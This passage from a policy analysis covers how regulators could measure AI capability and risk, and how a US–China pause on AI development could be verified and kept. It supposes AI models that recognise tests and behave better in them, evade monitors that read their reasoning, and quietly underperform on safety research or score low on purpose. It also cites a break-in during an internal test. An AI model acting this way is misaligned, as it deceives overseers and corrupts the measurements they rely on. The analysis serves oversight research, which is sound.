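where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and k is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best fit the known scores of many models on many tests. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap.

On a test with D = 140 and k = 0.1, a model at 150 answers 73 percent of the questions correctly and one at 160 answers 88 percent, so the test separates them well. Models at 190 and 200 score 99.3 and 99.8 percent, a difference of about two questions in 500. The best models, which regulators care about most, are therefore the hardest to measure unless somebody keeps writing harder tests.

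METR had this problem with a different scale, which measures the length of programming task a model can complete by how long a human would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available (Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Auditors could not have determined from this estimate whether a rule that took effect at 24 hours applied to the model.

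Lifland and colleagues recommend private tests, which reduce another source of error because a developer cannot train a model on questions the developer has never seen. But outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good, and each use of a test gives the company a chance to record them.

Auditors must also test a company's internal models, which are stronger than anything it sells. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the more recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. A regulator that tracked only released models would learn about a faster pace months late.

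### Tests that models recognise

The error in a score can be systematic, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reports more signs of this than for the previous model. It also reports that, in some tests, the model was better able to evade monitors that read its reasoning.

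Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4 percent of real tasks but recognises three quarters of all tests and always follows the rule in those. An auditor will find a rate of 1 percent. Running ten times as many tests will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. More realistic tests would help, as would records of the model's real work, though a company's customers may object to sharing those records.

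A compute auditor would also miss some problems with real work. Suppose a model does worse on safety research than on other work and doesn't tell anyone. On matched programming tasks, it completes 10 percent of the graded items when the company presents the work as safety research and 16 percent when it is presented as capability research.

A compute audit would correctly count all those hours as safety research, but the company would get only about five eighths of the results it expected from them. In Gan's model, that would lower safety productivity from the central value of 1 to about 0.63, below the 0.69 that learn-then-replay requires.

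To notice the gap, an auditor would have to give the model the same kind of task under both descriptions and grade the results. This matters more as AI agents do more of the research, because counting hours does not measure how much the agents' work improves safety.

### Estimating the danger itself

Risk is the hardest of these quantities to verify because nobody can observe it directly. Assessors instead rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tests, monitoring data and expert judgement support the argument, but a weakness in any part of it weakens the whole case.

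METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One piece of evidence was a survey about how staff used the models. METR considered it weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial acceleration of research before full automation. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been true, but a regulator would have had no good reason to accept it on this evidence.

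Much of the evidence was also private. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, and METR had seen some of this material only through other work with the company.

For its October study, METR had much better access, including to scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible explanations, so even the people who saw everything were unsure how to interpret it. In Hart's terms, METR could observe the facts, but a court could not verify them.

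Expert expectations have also differed widely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast. People can at least partly measure speed, but estimates of catastrophe differ by far more.

A track record would take too long to show that the risk is low. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that a company's hazard is below 1 percent a month, and its only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong. It would need 299 months of such evidence, or about 25 years, because 0.99^n first falls below 0.05 when n is 299. The company would replace its models many times in that period.

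Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical system that continuously updates its estimate of risk. It predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with the real behaviour, and uses the difference to revise its estimates about the AI system's underlying data, hardware and models. This could be useful for gradual faults, but the risk is still inferred, and the guarantees depend on stated assumptions. A model that behaves normally until it causes a disaster would provide very little evidence for updating the risk estimate beforehand.

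If several assessors judge the same company, the law must also specify how to combine their estimates. Under a ceiling of 1 percent a month, a company with estimates of 0.2, 0.8 and 3 percent would pass if the law used the median, 0.8 percent, but fail if it used the mean, 1.33 percent.

### Hidden capabilities and mutual restraint

Poor measurement also affects what companies will do voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that can rise with the gap, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

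A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's, with α greater than β. If two equal firms advance exactly as fast as safety, each expects future profits of

1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current annual profit, where r is the discount rate. If both race forever with a constant hazard λ, the figure is 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ). Take r = 10 percent, α − β = 6 percent and g = 0.5. Restraint is then worth 14.3 years of current profit. Racing is worth 25 if there is no danger, the same 14.3 at a hazard of 3 percent a year, and only 11.1 at 5 percent.

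Above 3 percent, both firms would therefore gain from restraint, but each might gain even more by racing while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, mutual racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When the hazard is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

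All of this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that deploy their internal models after a fixed delay and keep them hidden until then. Restraint is then harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. With g = 0.5, a firm that races while its rival keeps to the pace of safety gains half a month of full-speed progress if the delay is one month, and three months if it is six.

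This version of the model assumes that a hidden capability causes no risk until the firm deploys it. That is too optimistic, as the break-in at Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test shows. The model also takes the speed of safety research as given. Its main point probably holds without either assumption, which is awkward for the MONITOR Act, because a licence that delays the release of a finished AI model also lengthens the time during which rivals cannot see it, unless the law requires the company to disclose what it has in the laboratory.

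### Publication, resident evaluators and margins

Companies could disclose a good deal before a law requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Regular figures from several companies would show rivals whether the others were holding back. But each company now chooses its own methods, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standard ones.

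Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to appear where false statements are costly. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial reports or a dedicated law. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully. It would not stop deliberate deception or a conspiracy that leaders don't know about.

Lifland and colleagues propose a duty to publish the safety research itself, which goes further because it largely removes the need to classify. It may also expose poor work by a model, since outsiders could rerun published experiments and notice that the model had abandoned a promising solution for no good reason. The proposal allows limited exceptions, which will need watching because a company can often argue that a study of how to defeat its safeguards is too dangerous to publish.

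For material that has to stay secret, resident evaluators are the better remedy. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could follow a project over months, compare the logs with what researchers say they are doing, and see internal models before release. Having several organisations makes it less likely that one friendly evaluator decides the outcome. The company's right to redact remains the main weakness. A law could let companies withhold technical details from the public but require evaluators to send the full report to a government agency with legal powers.

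Neither remedy makes the measurements exact, so a trigger should sit below the level that really matters. Suppose legislators want a safeguard to apply at 155 points on a capability index, and that measured scores have a standard error of 1.8 points, about what the interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score suggests:

| Trigger | Chance of catching a model truly at 155 | Chance of a false alarm for a model truly at 150 |
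|---|---|---|
| 155 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 152 | 95% | 13% |
| 150 | 99.7% | 50% |

A trigger at 152 seems reasonable if the safeguard is an extra round of testing. If the safeguard is a long pause, the 13 percent would be a serious drawback, and paying for better tests would make more sense than widening the margin.

A regulator can allow for audit error by setting a limit stricter than its target, but only if the target is larger than the error. If an audit of compute can be wrong by 6 percentage points, a regulator that wants to keep capability research below 20 percent of compute can set the limit at 14 percent. A regulator that wants to keep it below 5 percent would need a limit below zero, so it would have to use a cruder rule that is easier to check, such as switching off some of the chips.

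A margin based on random error also does not protect against a model that deliberately scores 20 points too low. For that case, the regulator can use training compute, which the model cannot influence. It could presume that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute is above the limit unless the company proves otherwise, as the EU does at 10^25 operations.

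## A pause between rival countries

An American or European regulator can put the burden of proof on a company at home, but not on a company in China. A government that slows its own developers therefore needs either a comfortable lead or an agreement with its rivals. The most detailed proposal for an agreement is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it.

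In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Each declares its chips and admits the other's inspectors, and companies may train models only in audited data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. They pause in 2035, when models match top human experts, and restart in 2040.

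The authors think something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it happens, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Slowing down alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out when two rival countries could keep such a pause. It takes the scenario used earlier for the monthly risk cap, in which full speed carries a 75 percent risk, and adds a second country six months behind the leader. This follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which is copying or stealing the leader's methods.

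If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose its own research adds a to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G. It then catches up in

ln(1 + u)/δ months, with u = δG/a.

If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4, and catching up takes about twice as long as one would expect from the size of the lead. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to match the AI Futures Project's 12-month figure, so that figure is an assumption.

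A leader that spends those 12 months on safety research lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. The starting figure is above 75 because the follower's models are dangerous too. If the leader pauses any longer, the follower overtakes it.

Domestic limits can raise global risk. A risk ceiling that slows the leader only once it binds lowers the leader's risk, but if the follower is racing, it raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader spends its extra months near the end, where the follower can catch up with very capable and poorly protected models. The compute floors that Lifland and colleagues give as an example lower global risk from 80 to 41 percent. The ceiling they prefer therefore has a serious problem, unless an agreement binds the rival too.

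If both countries pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, the risk falls to 7 percent. A 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to complete the advance can end the danger from the other's models. If it can't, the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

### The temptation to cheat

Gan then treats the agreement as a game in which each government either pauses or secretly advances. The numbers show what one country receives:

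| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country's payoff depends on survival, which is worth 1, and control over the most powerful AI, which is worth another 4. The two countries share the value of control equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that makes it.

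Gan assumed all of these values and says there is no evidence for how much to value survival or control. The game shows how the parts of an agreement depend on one another, but its dates are not forecasts.

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and receive 1.0 instead of 2.5. Inspections change this if they find a breach while the other country can still respond. Let m be the rate of findings per month and w the *response window*, the time before a secret advance succeeds. Inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating does not pay if

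3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. This is a surprisingly low standard. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough, because a cheat who is caught loses much more than a successful one gains.

Monitoring costs each country 27m in Gan's example. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest response window at which both conditions hold is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

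Deterrence of this kind offers little protection against a government that miscalculates and cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, such a government succeeds 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries paid as much for monitoring as they were willing to at the start of the pause, inspectors would catch only about half of breaches in time.

### Why a fixed agreement weakens

If both countries obey the pause, the follower stays exactly as far behind as before, but both keep adding chips. Compute in Gan's scenario grows sixteenfold in 24 months, so by the square-root rule, a secret programme that starts after 24 months does its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls by only about half, because more chips do not speed up the part of its progress that comes from copying.

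| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but they would cost more than either country gains from the pause, so at the next review both countries would rather race than keep paying for them. The agreement ends even though neither country has broken it and the visible gap has not changed.

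An inspection standard written on the first day also goes out of date. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year is good enough at the start. But if the follower begins to cheat in month 12, inspectors can find the breach ten months later and still meet the standard, more than a month after the follower has overtaken the leader.

Negotiators can extend the agreement in several ways. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. Only 4.2 months of Gan's 36-month pause then remain, so the pause ends before a country that cheats could catch up. *Matched safety research*, a verified promise that the follower will do as much safety work as the leader, extends cooperation to month 25.5. This research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, and a country that cheats loses that benefit.

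Slow responses shorten the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation lasts only through month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the example, the agreement cannot start.

All this assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a victory in itself. In the scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower has no reason to cheat.

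The size of the risk also matters, because a treaty can fail if the risk is either too high or too low. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the scenario, an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovers a breach would then rather leave it unanswered than join the race, so its threat to race doesn't deter a breach. Six months of safety research lower the risk enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full speed carries a risk of only 25 percent, the threat works immediately, but the countries gain so little from the pause that they will pay for monitoring only through month 0.1, or about three days.

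### Equal rivals and growing stocks of chips

Unlike Gan's example, Plan A deliberately lets companies in several countries reach the frontier, so by 2035 no country has much of a lead. If two countries are equal, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, and whether the agreement holds depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan's agreement holds through month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never holds if six months are enough.

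Compute also grows more slowly in Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes the scenario's growth rate for 2034 to 2040 as 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which means between 26 percent and a doubling. Gan's window between equal countries is

w(d) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)],

where d is the month of the pause, Δ is the decisive lead in months, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, half that of compute. With Δ = 12 and the other assumptions unchanged, the agreement lasts about 22 months if compute doubles every year and about 60 months if it grows by 26 percent. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. On these assumptions, a strict limit on new chips could keep the agreement alive for the whole period, and a loose one would not come close.

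Forethought's main worry is that the deal could collapse after the chips have been built. Under Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an uncontrolled race to superintelligence about five times as fast. At that rate, a race that would have taken a year before this growth could take less than a day by 2040, which is far too fast for any inspection.

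Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States builds its new data centres in, for example, Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country can destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. The chips also stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. If this works, a country that cheats is left with roughly the chips it had before the deal, and growth in compute no longer shortens the response window.

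Forethought doubts that governments would carry out a threat to destroy a rival's data centres if the rival broke the pause. A country that did so must expect to lose its own data centres, and by the mid-2030s most of the economy may depend on them. The threat is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that a government could have good reason to make it but not to carry it out. Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be huge and wants it to be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. He also accepts that governments might back down if a breach seemed only moderately dangerous.

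Forethought leans towards stopping chip production instead and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that plentiful compute would let developers use safer, less efficient methods. Forethought has the better argument about the order of the steps, because governments that start with few chips can add more once they know that inspections work, while cutting back from many would mean destroying valuable property. But better software would also shorten the response window, so this version would need regular reviews too.

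Hidden chips seem a smaller problem. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. According to a comment in the forum discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. In Gan's model, a project with a thirtieth of the usual research compute and no new chips would need about 14 years for an advance that takes 18 months at full speed. The project would move faster if it could use published research, which is plentiful under Plan A.

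### What should end the pause

Kokotajlo says that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, so 2040 is a target date and ending the pause depends on safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) grades several conditions for loosening or ending a limit on training compute by how accurately each tracks the danger and how easily others can verify it.

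| Condition | Who could verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone | Says nothing about the danger |
| Enough progress on safety | A council of experts appointed by the signatories | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |
| No serious AI incidents | Courts and public incident databases | Says little about stronger models, and someone could stage an incident |
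| A breach or other extraordinary event | Inspectors can report it, but each government decides whether to leave | Governments dispute one another's reasons |

A safety condition is the most accurate, but nobody has yet written one that experts accept. Finke considers a test in which well-paid attackers fail to get harmful output from a model. In one such test, attackers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a council that had approved a restart based on the first result would have been wrong.

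A breach is an even less reliable condition. In 2023 Russia accused the United States of breaking New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the two countries, and suspended its participation. North Korea announced in 2003 that it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. An AI agreement should therefore say what evidence establishes a breach and let the injured country suspend its own limits in proportion to it. Otherwise, a government that wants to leave could use a minor violation as an excuse to end the whole agreement.

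Finke recommends that the agreement first run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limit, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, about the time the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken.

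Five years is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. A known end date helps in that example, because cheating becomes pointless once the restart is closer than the catch-up time. Since the critical window is 6.89 months, a pause fixed to end by month 25.8 would have no vulnerable period. The countries could agree on a series of two-year pauses, but each renewal would need stricter inspections or fewer chips than the last, because the catch-up time would keep falling.

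The treaty also needs a default in case the parties cannot agree when the pause is due to end. Finke would require their consent to continue, so any country could end the pause by refusing. If the treaty instead required consent to end the pause, any country could prolong it. That rule is safer while all the countries comply, but it gives a country that has lost patience a stronger reason to cheat. A short extension during which talks continue therefore seems a better default than either.

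### Limits that the parties could revise

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good example of a treaty whose members revised its limits by an agreed procedure. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first, developed countries only had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

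They did not need a new treaty for this. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years, and the members can then adjust the limits for chemicals already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment normally binds all members after six months, even those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder because the addition binds only the countries that ratify it.

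The procedure worked partly because a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and a fund paid developing countries to switch. According to Finke, no country has ever withdrawn.

An AI agreement could copy the division between easy and hard changes. A council could review the compute limit every six months, and the United States and China could adjust it together without ratifying a new treaty. Changing what the treaty measures would still require a new one. The limits would have to apply from the first day, because AI changes too quickly to wait as the ozone negotiators did. They began in 1985 with a convention that mainly promised research and agreed on binding limits two years later.

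An AI agreement cannot allow as much time to detect violations as the ban on CFCs did. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again after 2012, and scientists reported it only in 2018. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. That delay harmed the ozone layer but gave no country power over another, whereas in Gan's example a delay of seven months can decide the contest.

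### Inspections that give away secrets

Gan's monitoring cost covers staff and equipment, but inspections also reveal to a rival how a country's best systems work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also endanger a country. Gan leaves this loss out of the game. Adding a loss of 0.5 for each country would leave each with only 1.0 to spend on monitoring, raise the critical window to 10.3 months, and shorten the agreement from almost 19 months to less than six. If the loss were more than 0.64, the agreement would never start.

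Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that verification may leak sensitive information, but argue that a race would be worse. That is a good answer for a government that already believes the danger is great, but it will not persuade one that doubts it.

Plan A largely removes the secrets instead. Companies publish their training methods and the activity in their research data centres, so rivals and independent scientists can notice a dangerous experiment almost at once, and inspectors have fewer secrets left to reveal. This openness has serious drawbacks. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* points out that companies would lose their intellectual property and the United States would lose part of its lead, and considers more limited third-party audits more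 likely. Forethought adds that China would be in a much stronger position if the deal later collapsed.

Data centres that serve customers would remain private under Plan A, so inspectors would have to confirm, without reading customers' data, that nobody trains models there. A follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, calls for engineers to speed up work on audits that preserve privacy and on equipment that restricts existing data centres to running finished models. Both would reduce how much private information inspections reveal. The equipment would be especially useful because a government could install it in its own country before any treaty exists.
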